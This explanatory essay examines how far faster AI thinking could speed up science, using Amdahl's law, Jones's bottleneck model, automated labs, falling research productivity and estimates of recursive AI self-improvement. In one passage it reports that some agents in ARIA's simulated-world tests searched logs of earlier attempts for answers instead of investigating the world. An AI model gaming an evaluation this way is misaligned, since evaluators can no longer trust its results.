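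Later knowledge can also leak into the training text, for instance through a modern preface to an old book. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) introduces TypewriterLM and tests it and similar models on 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. The models generally seemed free of knowledge from after their cut-offs. But a model that recalls few events from before its cut-off would also fail to recall later ones that had leaked in, so the test can't rule out leaks.

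Another approach is to test a modern model on a disguised problem. Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, in *AInstein*, turned known discoveries into puzzles without the technical terms. The experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows why disguises matter. A model with 20 billion parameters had to pick which of two explanations reinterpreted existing ideas, as Einstein's did when he dropped Lorentz's ether. It was right in 87% of 60 trials with the real names, but in only 48% when the experimenters replaced them, which is no better than guessing. Relativity was the exception, at 100% with or without the names, because the model could recognise the formula 1/√(1 − v²) in any notation. The model was small by the standards of 2026 and larger ones may do better, but a correct answer about relativity is poor evidence that a model could have discovered it.

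Models can't recall the laws of an invented physics, since nobody has published them. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a test in which models infer unfamiliar laws, formulate them, make predictions and review the results. ARIA (2026), a British government agency that funds research, gives AI agents simulated worlds whose hidden rules they have to find. It counts each model's best result from three runs, so a model that succeeds in 30% of runs would have about a 66% chance of passing. In early trials, some agents searched the logs of previous attempts for the answers instead of investigating the world.

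## Research steps that faster thinking cannot shorten

Even when scientists know which measurement they need and have the means to make it, they have to wait for the result. Cells take time to grow, and large instruments take years to build. Necessary steps like these are bottlenecks, which limit the speed of the whole process however fast the other steps become. If research contains many bottlenecks, someone who thinks a thousand times faster may do the work only a few times faster.

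### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about computers that split a task among several processors. Suppose a project takes one year, and a share s of that year goes into thinking. If thinking becomes k times faster, it takes only s/k of a year, while the rest of the project still takes 1 − s. The new total is (1 − s) + s/k, which gives Amdahl's law:

speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/k)

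| Share of the time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

A researcher who spends half their time on experiments gains almost as much from thinking ten times faster as from thinking a thousand times faster, because the experiments take just as long either way. Einstein developed general relativity almost entirely at a desk, so he is an unusually favorable example of what faster thinking alone can do.

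### Cells, vaccines and colliders

Some common waits look very long to a researcher who thinks a thousand times faster than a human:

| Step | Calendar time | Thinking time at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| One division of *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium | 20 minutes | 2 weeks |
| One division of a human cell | About a day | Nearly 3 years |
| Copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells | Up to a week | 19 years |
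| Testing Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine in people, up to its authorisation | 9 months | About 750 years |
| Building the Large Hadron Collider, from approval to first beam | Nearly 14 years | Nearly 14,000 years |

The figures for cells and DNA come from *Levers for Biological Progress*, by the biology writer Niko McCarty. He thinks slow experiments are probably the greatest bottleneck in biology, because they limit how many ideas anyone can test.

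Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the design of their Covid-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists released the virus's genome. American regulators authorised it on 18 December. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have shortened the time between the genome's release and authorisation by less than 1%. But the designers needed only two days because of years of earlier research on similar vaccines, and a superintelligence might have shortened that research considerably.

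Much of the wait came from the final trial, in which about 30,000 volunteers received either the vaccine or a placebo, and researchers waited for enough volunteers to catch the virus. At the main analysis there were 196 cases, 185 of them in the placebo group. With twice as many volunteers, the cases would have accumulated about twice as fast, so money can shorten this kind of wait. But finding out what happens ten years after a dose takes ten years, however many volunteers there are.

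Theorists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, but physicists did not discover it until 2012. They found it using the Large Hadron Collider, an accelerator near Geneva that was approved in 1994 and started up in 2008.

### Jones's model of bottlenecks

Benjamin Jones, the economist who described the burden of knowledge, has developed a more general model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He divides research into tasks that people or machines can do, and counts microscopes and particle accelerators as machines along with AI. The effect of AI on a field then depends on the share of tasks it can perform, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the other tasks hold up the work. At a given state of knowledge:

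rate of progress = constant × (average of rᶿ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

Here r is the output at each task, and θ sets the strength of the bottlenecks. The lower θ is, the more the weakest tasks determine the result. At θ = −1, the formula gives a harmonic mean, as Amdahl's law does. If a project has two equally important tasks, each with an output of 1, and the output of one rises to a million, the ordinary average rises to about 500,000, but the harmonic mean rises only to about 2.

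Inputs other than labour make up about a third of research spending. If these inputs became infinitely productive and θ were −1, the rate of progress would rise by a factor of:

(1 − 1/3)⁻² = 2.25

Amdahl's law gives a factor of only 1.5 for the same shares. Jones's figure is higher because a laboratory whose machines cost nothing to run can spend the money it saves on people, which adds another factor of 1.5.

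Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, asked in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much progress each further gain in intelligence brings. In Jones's model, with the same assumptions, these returns diminish quickly. Machines that are 10 times as productive raise the rate of progress by a factor of 1.68. The factor is 2.04 for machines 100 times as productive and 2.18 for machines 1,000 times as productive.

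The limits rise steeply if AI also takes over tasks that people do now:

| Human research tasks that AI takes over | Upper limit in Jones's model | Upper limit if the laboratory cannot shift its money |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 25% | 4 | 2 |
| 50% | 9 | 3 |
| 90% | 225 | 15 |

Jones gives the limits of 2.25, 4 and 225, and the others follow from his formula. All assume infinitely productive machines. To speed up progress tenfold, an AI would have to take over slightly more than half of the human tasks, however well it did them.

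Even these limits are generous, because they assume AI could make telescopes, chemicals and buildings infinitely productive. AI may be able to do so for only half of the non-human inputs. In that case, the rate of progress rises by 44% instead of 125% if people keep all their present tasks. If AI takes over 90% of those tasks, the limit falls from 225 times the present rate to about 18 times.

Jones expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly every task is thinking, but perhaps only modest ones in drug development and particle physics. He has not measured the shares for these fields, so this contrast is a prediction. He suggests measuring such shares with tests like PaperBench, which divides the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. When he wrote, the best AI could replicate about 21% of the work.

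Jones takes his value for θ from an earlier study of hundreds of fields, where the median was about −1. That study compared teams with different people rather than different machines, so it is only indirect evidence. Jones also points out that his computer takes a minute to invert a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, and that economics has not sped up nearly as much. This shows that making one task very fast is not enough to speed up a whole field to the same degree, but a superintelligence would speed up far more than one task.

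The model also describes progress per dollar. Money can pay for more people, but it cannot make a human cell divide in an hour, so the model may overestimate progress in fields with long unavoidable waits. It may underestimate progress if a superintelligence finds ways to skip some tasks.

### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei lists five things that could limit even a very intelligent system. The outside world moves at its own speed, and experiments often have to run one after another. Some of the necessary data may not exist yet. Chaotic systems are hard to predict far ahead, even for an excellent forecaster. People impose limits, such as clinical trial rules. Nothing can get around the laws of physics. Amodei expects such a system to get around many of the other limits over time, for instance by inventing a cell test to replace a slow animal experiment.

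In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei guesses that powerful AI could make as much progress in biology in 5 to 10 years as human biologists would make in 50 to 100. By powerful AI he means millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He argues that perhaps one major discovery a year, often a new technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology, and that such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers.

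Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Amodei uses this as an example of research held back more by a lack of ingenuity than by a lack of experiments. He is only partly right, because researchers did not recognise CRISPR as a defence until 2005, when they had sequenced enough viruses to find matching DNA. He also notes that the same few people often make several major discoveries, which suggests that skill matters.

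Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress happening in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. His position is consistent, even though both would be speedups of at least a hundredfold. Suppose every discovery requires five year-long experiments in a row, and a superintelligence starts 1,000 projects every year. It would finish nothing for five years and then make 1,000 discoveries a year. A superintelligence that depends on slow experiments might therefore make no discoveries for years and then become extraordinarily productive.

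Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, uses Amdahl's law to explain Amodei's guess that AI could fit a century of scientific progress into a decade. If 90% of scientific labour is routine and 10% is a chain of insights, each dependent on the one before, the speedup cannot exceed tenfold.

This agreement only weakly supports the estimate, because Liang assumes the 10% rather than measuring it. At 5% the maximum speedup would be 20, and at 20% it would be 5. An overall speedup of 10 also requires the routine work to take no time. Liang considers a tenfold speedup of that work plausible, but Amdahl's law then gives an overall speedup of only 5.3, and the century takes 19 years.

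A bigger problem is that Liang's model is about human thinking and leaves out physical delays, which are a large part of Amodei's reason for caution. A superintelligence should be able to speed up insights the most, and Liang accepts that a system thinking 100 times faster than a human could fit a year of insights into a few days. But if half of the routine 90% consists of waiting for experiments, and everything else becomes a thousand times faster, the whole speeds up by a factor of only 2.2.

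### The factories behind the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, brought together many of the best physicists of the time. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) reports that about 4% of its nearly $1.9 billion cost went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, and some 80% to producing enriched uranium and plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that scientists alone could not have produced the bomb. In October 2026, the management scholar Gautam Mukunda used these spending figures in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, published in The Korea Times, to argue that intelligence by itself achieves less than AI companies expect.

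But we can't infer a share of the time from a share of the cost, because the laboratory and the factories worked in parallel. Los Alamos had finished designing its uranium bomb by February 1945, but the factories needed until July to produce enough uranium for it, so faster designers would not have made that bomb available any sooner. In 1944, Los Alamos discovered that its original design for the plutonium bomb would not work with plutonium from reactors, and it took another year to develop and test a much more difficult one. Better designers might have saved part of that year.

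Better design could also make up for a shortage of factories. In a comment under his post, Wellerstein recounts that after the first test, Oppenheimer proposed using the uranium from the existing bomb to make several bombs of the newer, more efficient type. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, refused because he wanted no delay. Design work was a small part of the budget, but it affected how many bombs could be made from the factories' output.

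### Getting more from each experiment

A better researcher may need fewer experiments. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium, and a test takes a week. Testing the compounds one at a time would take almost ten years on average. A cleverer researcher gives each compound a ten-digit binary number and prepares ten mixtures. The first contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. The researcher tests all ten mixtures at once. After a week, the mixtures that killed the bacterium show which digits of the right compound's number are 1, and the other digits must be 0.

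This experimental design reduces a decade of work to a week, but it works only if the compounds do not interfere with one another. Greater intelligence cannot shorten the wait below one week, or guarantee success with fewer than ten such yes-or-no tests, because nine tests have only 512 possible outcomes.

Better drugs would also shorten clinical trials. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Amodei writes that trials are slow in large part because most new drugs barely work, and that the average cancer drug extends survival by only a few months.

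Researchers can also measure something that changes sooner than the outcome they care about. Amodei hopes for reliable biological markers of age, so that researchers need not wait decades to learn whether a drug slows ageing. But such substitutes can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign. A trial found in 1989 that patients died more often on two of these drugs than on a placebo.

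Simulation could replace some experiments. McCarty hopes for a virtual cell that accurately imitates a real one, but he thinks building it will require many more experiments on real cells. Biologists often cannot predict even whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in *E. coli*.

Better tools shorten the remaining experiments. Replacing *E. coli* with *Vibrio natriegens*, a bacterium that divides every 9.4 minutes, could halve the wait for cells to grow in some work. Cheaper methods also let scientists run more experiments at once. McCarty reports that the price of sequencing a human genome fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 by 2021. The price of making new DNA also fell a lot after 2000, but it has not fallen since 2020.

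A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong forum discussion, doubts that anyone can be confident that most of these bottlenecks are unavoidable. That is a fair objection to treating today's waits as permanent. But researchers must still test a new method against the old one, which takes at least one round of slow experiments.

### What automated laboratories have measured

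In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. To find out how many experiments this saves, Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed 42 studies, mostly of materials and chemicals. Their main measure is:

acceleration factor = experiments the comparison method needs ÷ experiments the software needs

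The median factor was 6. By Amdahl's law, if a project's time is split evenly between thinking and experiments, thinking a thousand times faster makes the project only about twice as fast. If the project also needs only a sixth as many experiments, it runs about 12 times as fast.

Software that chooses which experiments to run can reduce the number needed, but the size of the reduction varies widely. One system found good battery electrolytes with a third as many trials as a random search. In a simulated test of another, which made thin films of palladium, 100 experiments chosen by the software achieved as much as 10,000 random ones. The reduction tended to be larger when the software had more ingredients or settings to adjust, because a random search then wastes more of its attempts.

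But most studies compared the software with random choices, which few chemists would make. A random search needs 69 experiments for an even chance of finding something in the top 1%, and a sixfold reduction would bring that to about 12. An experienced chemist might also need far fewer than 69. Only a few studies compared the software with human choices. Many others looked up the results of old experiments in a table instead of running new ones, and just 40% of the articles on self-driving laboratories measured performance.

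*Autonomous Materials Exploration by Integrating Automated Phase Identification and AI-Assisted Human Reasoning* (2026) reports a test that measured the quality of results instead of speed. After 100 rounds, the software's best result was expected to score 1.8 to 2 times as high as the best from a random search. According to Adesiji and colleagues, this kind of advantage is usually largest after 10 to 20 experiments for each setting the software can adjust.

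Language models can now speed up analysis and help plan experiments, but researchers still have to do the laboratory work. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a group of immunologists describe giving their data to OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro. They believe that it would have led them to the underlying mechanism within minutes, and they found things in its analysis that they had missed despite their expertise. Its response also included several experiments that they would have to do before publishing.

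OpenAI went further with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, whose robots carried out experiments that GPT-5 designed. The aim was to lower the cost of making proteins without living cells. GPT-5 tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds and beat the previous best result after three. It reduced the cost by 40%, and *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* also reports 27% more protein per litre.

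According to R&D World, the work took six months, or about a month per round. Each round tested about 6,000 mixtures. If the robots had run the reactions one at a time, at four hours each, the work would have taken more than 16 years. Running them in parallel saved most of that time, but GPT-5 still had to wait for each round to finish before it could learn from the results. A model that thought a thousand times faster would probably have finished only slightly sooner.

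The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the limitations significant. The cost figure is for one standard test protein, and improving a recipe is easier than discovering a new principle. The comparison with the previous best result also doesn't show how much of the gain came from GPT-5's choices and how much from testing 36,000 mixtures, so human experts with the same robots might have done nearly as well.

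Automated laboratories can also produce mistakes faster. A 2023 paper reported that the A-Lab in Berkeley had made dozens of new materials within days. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* says that the paper needed a correction after outside researchers questioned its claims.

Some faults are hard for robots to notice. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out why a project kept failing. A chemical had been leaking from a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction. Rodriques thinks a robot would have to pick up the dish and see the oily film on its surface to notice the problem. A superintelligence that received only the planned measurements could suspect contamination, but it would need further experiments to find the source.

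## Why each further discovery costs more effort

Research would probably slow down even if experiments took no time. Scientists tend to make the easier discoveries first, and nobody can make the same discovery twice. Noahpinion quotes the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange as saying that "we cannot find more than once a system of the world to establish", and Newton had already established one. A superintelligence would start with the discoveries human scientists haven't made, so its progress would depend heavily on how quickly those get harder.

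### Whether any revolutions are left

Simonton suggests in *Is Scientific Genius Obsolete?* that science may no longer have any use for genius. He defines a genius as someone whose ideas are original, useful and surprising. Geniuses used to found new disciplines, as Galileo did with telescopic astronomy, or overturn existing ones, as Darwin did. Simonton suspects that every possible discipline may already exist and that the basic principles of the natural sciences are very unlikely to change again.

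He expects science to continue, but compares future scientists to Olympic athletes, who still win gold medals but beat the old record by a fraction of a second. He also thinks a first-rate scientist may need more intelligence today than a genius needed in the seventeenth century. On this view, a superintelligence would be very good at research but would have few revolutions left to make.

Simonton's example of a revolution that failed to catch on is Stephen Wolfram's 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*. One example is weak evidence, because most proposed revolutions have always failed. Lagrange's remark should also make us cautious, because Einstein replaced Newton's system of the world about a century after Lagrange died in 1813. Simonton allows that a testable theory unifying all four fundamental forces, a more ambitious version of what Einstein was looking for, would show that genius is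 not extinct.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

Nobody can count the revolutions still to come, but economists can measure what progress costs now. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues used this measure:

research productivity = growth rate ÷ number of researchers

If a technology keeps improving by the same percentage each year while the number of researchers working on it grows, research productivity is falling. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. (Charles Jones is not the Benjamin Jones who described the burden of knowledge.)

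The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The growth rate stayed at roughly 35% a year from the early 1970s, but by 2014 it took more than 18 times as many researchers to sustain it as it had at the start. The paper also reports declines in research productivity, the growth achieved per researcher, for crops and new drugs. In the American economy as a whole, the number of researchers had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had slowed, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. It halves about every 13 years, so the country must double its research effort in that time to keep growing at the same rate.

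The size of the decline depends on whether one measures growth in percentage or absolute terms. *Scientific stagnation*, a collection of notes on this literature, quotes a calculation by Benjamin Jones for the twentieth century, when the number of American research workers rose about 19-fold and productivity rose about sixfold. If the percentage growth rate was constant, each worker in 2000 contributed about 5% as much growth as a worker in 1900. But 1% of a much larger economy is a bigger gain. Jones measured absolute gains, and found that a worker in 2000 contributed 32% as much.

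Another criticism comes from a 2024 paper, quoted by Noahpinion, in which Ekerdt and Wu argue that the average ability of researchers falls as the profession expands, because the most able people enter first. They estimate a fall of 37% to 53%, which a country would need 1.6 to 2.1 times as many researchers to offset. An effect of that size is a small part of a 41-fold decline but, if the periods are comparable, would be a large part of the threefold decline in Jones's calculation.

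Adding more AI researchers would not mean adding less able ones, because the millionth copy is as able as the first. An AI would also avoid much of the burden of knowledge, which Jones proposed as an alternative to the idea that easy discoveries are running out. So the human record probably exaggerates how fast research productivity would fall for an AI, though nobody has worked out by how much.

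Easy discoveries still run out, including in AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) mentions two early gains. Developers removed duplicated text from their training data and corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes helped a lot, but developers can't get the same gains from them again.

*Scientific stagnation* also gives a reason not to extrapolate from the human record. A genius today is intelligent in much the same way as a genius 1,500 years ago, so the whole record comes from one kind of mind. Technologies often follow an S-curve, with a slow start, a period of rapid growth and then a plateau. AI might start a new S-curve that levels off far higher, but this argument doesn't show how high.

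### The growth equation

Economists describe the race between effort and difficulty with this equation:

growth rate of knowledge = c × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the stock of knowledge, S is research effort, and c is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly research gets harder as knowledge grows. If β is 1, doubling the stock of knowledge halves the growth rate that a given effort can achieve. If β is 0, research never gets harder.

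The exponent λ measures how much of any additional effort is duplicated. Doubling the effort doubles growth if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ is 0.5.

Price's blindfolded apple-pickers, from the earlier discussion of multiple discoveries, show how duplication arises. If 100 people each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random, they pick about 95 different apples. A thousand people pick about 632, which is 6.6 times as many. Ten thousand people pick nearly all of them, which is only 1.6 times as many as a thousand people pick. The equation treats λ as a constant, but in this example it falls from about 0.8 for the first tenfold increase in pickers to about 0.2 for the second.

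Copies of an AI could avoid some duplication by keeping a shared list of who is working on what, whereas competing human laboratories often keep their plans secret. But sharing information takes effort. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that developers who put more agents on a problem will get more loss and repetition. Duplication should be less of a problem for a single AI that thinks a thousand times faster, because it doesn't have to repeat its own work.

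The returns to research effort combine the two exponents:

r = λ ÷ β

If research effort grows steadily, r is the number of times knowledge doubles each time cumulative effort doubles. It is high when researchers duplicate little work and the difficulty of making discoveries rises slowly.

### A thousandfold increase in effort

Suppose λ is 0.5, β is 1 and knowledge is growing by 2% a year when research effort rises a thousandfold and stays there. Such an increase is plausible for AI research. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers, and Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that one such company has enough computing power to run the equivalent of millions of top human researchers, once AI matches them at today's running costs.

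The square root of 1,000 is about 32, so growth jumps from 2% to about 63% a year. Then it declines, because every addition to knowledge makes the next one harder:

| Years after the increase | Growth rate | Knowledge (1 at the start) | Knowledge without the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 39% | 1.6 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 8.6% | 7.3 | 1.2 |
| 48 | 2% | 32 | 2 |
| 100 | 1% | 64 | 3 |

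After about 48 years, knowledge is again growing at 2%, but its level is about 32 times higher. With the original effort, reaching that level would take more than 1,500 years. So a researcher of fixed power does slow down, but only after going much further than human scientists would have in the same time.

By Jones's absolute measure, this researcher doesn't slow down. When β is 1, it adds the same amount of knowledge every year, and only the percentage growth rate falls. People could therefore agree on everything in the table and still disagree about whether a superintelligence would stall, depending on which measure they use.

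A bigger increase hardly changes how long the faster growth lasts. With a millionfold increase in effort, growth returns to 2% after almost exactly 50 years, but by then knowledge has risen 1,000-fold. In general, knowledge has risen by the following factor when growth falls back to its old rate:

(increase in effort)^r

Here r is 0.5, so a thousandfold increase in the number of researchers raises knowledge about 32-fold, the square root of 1,000. If the increase were in researchers' speed instead, λ might be close to 1. Then r would also be about 1, and knowledge would rise about 1,000-fold in the same half-century.

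### A researcher that enlarges its own effort

Human scientists' discoveries lead to more scientists only slowly, by making society richer. But if AI researchers find a way to run the same AI with half the computing power, they can run twice as many copies on the same computers, and these copies can look for the next improvement.

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that this does not follow if each improvement is harder to find than the last. When effort grows in proportion to A, the equation becomes:

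growth rate = constant × A^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates as A rises if r is above 1, meaning λ is larger than β. It stays constant if r is exactly 1 and fades if r is below 1.

Knowledge can still grow a great deal while its growth rate is falling. In the example with an r of 0.5, suppose that research effort also grows in proportion to A after its thousandfold jump. The growth rate then takes about 97 years to fall back to 2%, and by that time knowledge has risen 1,000-fold instead of 32-fold.

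*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the threshold with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. Above 1, each improvement leads to further improvements that add up to more than the original, and below 1 the effect dies out. Rapid progress may only reflect increased spending by companies, so it doesn't prove that the number is above 1. The number could also pass 1 before anybody noticed an acceleration.

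### Estimates of r for AI research

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r in three areas of AI research: computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured output by how quickly better software reduced the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality, and input by the number of papers published in each area.

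Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold. But the uncertainty is large, and for reinforcement learning their 90% interval runs from 0.38 to 2.71. Tadepalli compares some of these estimates with others:

| Area | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
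| Efficiency of recent AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

The list also includes an earlier range of 1 to 4 from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which argued that feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

A paper count is a poor measure of research effort. Ho and Whitfill point out that today's language models use "residual connections", an idea inspired by work on computer vision, so a count of papers on language models misses some of the effort behind them. They also estimated r from OpenAI's growth after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The company's spending on computing power rose about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training roughly tripled. These figures imply an r of about 0.96, so two reasonable ways of measuring effort give values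 on opposite sides of 1.

Chan and colleagues calculated what the central estimates would mean if AI did all the work and nothing else slowed progress. They averaged the estimates for the three areas, which gave a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Software efficiency now doubles about every four and a half months. In their calculation, each further doubling would take 76% as long as the one before, so progress would be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half.

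A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas duplicated work would make it less than double. With a λ of 1 and the same r, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months instead of 17. The difference isn't large, but it shows that the speed of an acceleration depends on λ and β separately, not only on their ratio.

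If the doublings continued to shorten by the same proportion, infinitely many of them would fit into about 19 months. Chan and colleagues note that this is impossible, because some problems have to be solved one after another and computers can run only so fast. Ho and Whitfill similarly say that even infinitely many of the best human AI researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes. Economists developed the equation for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, and nobody has been able to test it on a workforce that grows a thousandfold.

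There are other reasons to distrust the estimates. Computing power grew very quickly in the years they cover, and some new methods work much better on large computers than on small ones. Chan and colleagues note that this could make r look too high, because some of the gains attributed to software depended on hardware. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make r look too low. They also treat better AI as equivalent to more AI, although perhaps no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius. If so, r misses much of what a quality advantage would add.

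### Computing power as a limit

AI researchers need computing power to try out their ideas, and additional researchers don't bring any with them. Ho and Whitfill assume that computing power accounts for about two thirds of research spending at leading companies. In a common economic formula, this would give:

effective effort = (computing power)^(2/3) × (researchers)^(1/3)

With the same computers, eight times as many researchers then only double the effective effort, which divides r by three. The estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates fall below 1.

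There may be a limit to how far extra researchers can make up for a lack of computers, though even this formula has none. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers the kind of average that Benjamin Jones used for bottlenecks. With an exponent of −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. With Jones's exponent of −1 and equal weights for computers and researchers, the limit would be twofold. The limit is therefore very sensitive to the exponent, and the article quotes researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies AI trends, as saying that they know of no good estimate.

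*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily researchers can substitute for computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The estimates range from easily to hardly at all, depending on the statistical model used.

The number of experiments a company can run on a fixed stock of computers depends on how large each one has to be. It can run many if small models show what will work in large ones, but fewer and fewer if the experiments must grow along with the largest models. More efficient software would not help in the second case. It would reduce the computing that a given experiment needs, but it would also let companies train larger models with the same computers, and the experiments would have to grow to match. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software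 alone could not produce an explosion under these conditions. But researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and a superintelligence might find better ways of doing so.

Companies can also buy more computers. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for a decade and that the hardware itself improves about 1.5-fold a year. Together with a threefold annual gain from software, this increases effective computing power roughly tenfold every year. But they warn that effort may have to keep multiplying like this just to produce steady gains in ability. They expect any explosive growth to flatten into an S-curve eventually, though they don't know when.

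### More copies and better copies

The basic equation treats research effort as a single quantity, so it implies that enough weak researchers can do anything a strong one can. Tadepalli finds this implausible. It would mean, for example, that some number of first-year computer science students would together do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

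Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from capability. Efficiency is how much research an AI does with a given amount of computing power, on tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do. Efficiency and capability must both improve fast enough for an explosion to happen with a fixed number of people and computers.

If AI becomes more efficient without learning any new tasks, the tasks left to people become a bottleneck. If AI that can already do 90% of the tasks learns the remaining 10% but becomes no more efficient, the company has to spread the same computing power over more tasks, so its output increases once and then stops growing.

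Tadepalli calculated a value of r for each, and both must be above 1:

| | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |

The efficiency figure means that each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling required. The margin for capability is much wider. Tadepalli estimated it using data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The data cover how long a task an AI can complete, measured by the time the task takes a skilled person. In his baseline, each doubling of task length lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. If people still did half of all research, they would do 20% after one doubling and 8% after two.

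In computer simulations that varied the inputs over their plausible ranges, both values exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli stresses that the data are too poor to treat this as a 49% probability of an explosion. A more reliable result is that efficiency was the lower of the two values in 80% of cases. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Better measurements of efficiency would therefore reduce the uncertainty more than better measurements of anything else in the calculation.

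The capability estimate is less reassuring than its margin suggests. Tadepalli ranks research tasks by how long they take a person, which works well for programming but not for every kind of discovery. Special relativity, for instance, was hard to find for reasons that had little to do with how many hours it took to write down. His calculation also leaves out the computing power needed to run experiments and train new models, and a shortage of it could prevent an explosion even if both conditions held.

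### Feedback in 2026

One way to judge whether self-improvement has already taken off is to measure how much AI now helps AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues measure the ability of AI models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point made AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI speeds up engineers' work, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since companies introduced coding agents.

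The feedback thus has about 60% of the strength it needs to sustain itself. If it stayed at 60%, an improvement of one unit would lead to another 0.6 units, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5 units. The feedback would therefore add a great deal to the original improvement, but its effect would shrink with each round.

However, Cunningham and colleagues find that the gain per point has been rising. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calculation very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

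An acceleration could also be temporary. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, an AI's running cost has two parts, and AI researchers know how to reduce only one. By Amdahl's law, if the two parts are equal at first, reducing one can at most halve the total, so progress is fast for a while and then almost stops. The same happens when a method approaches a natural limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast by using the rest.

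### Why other sciences may differ

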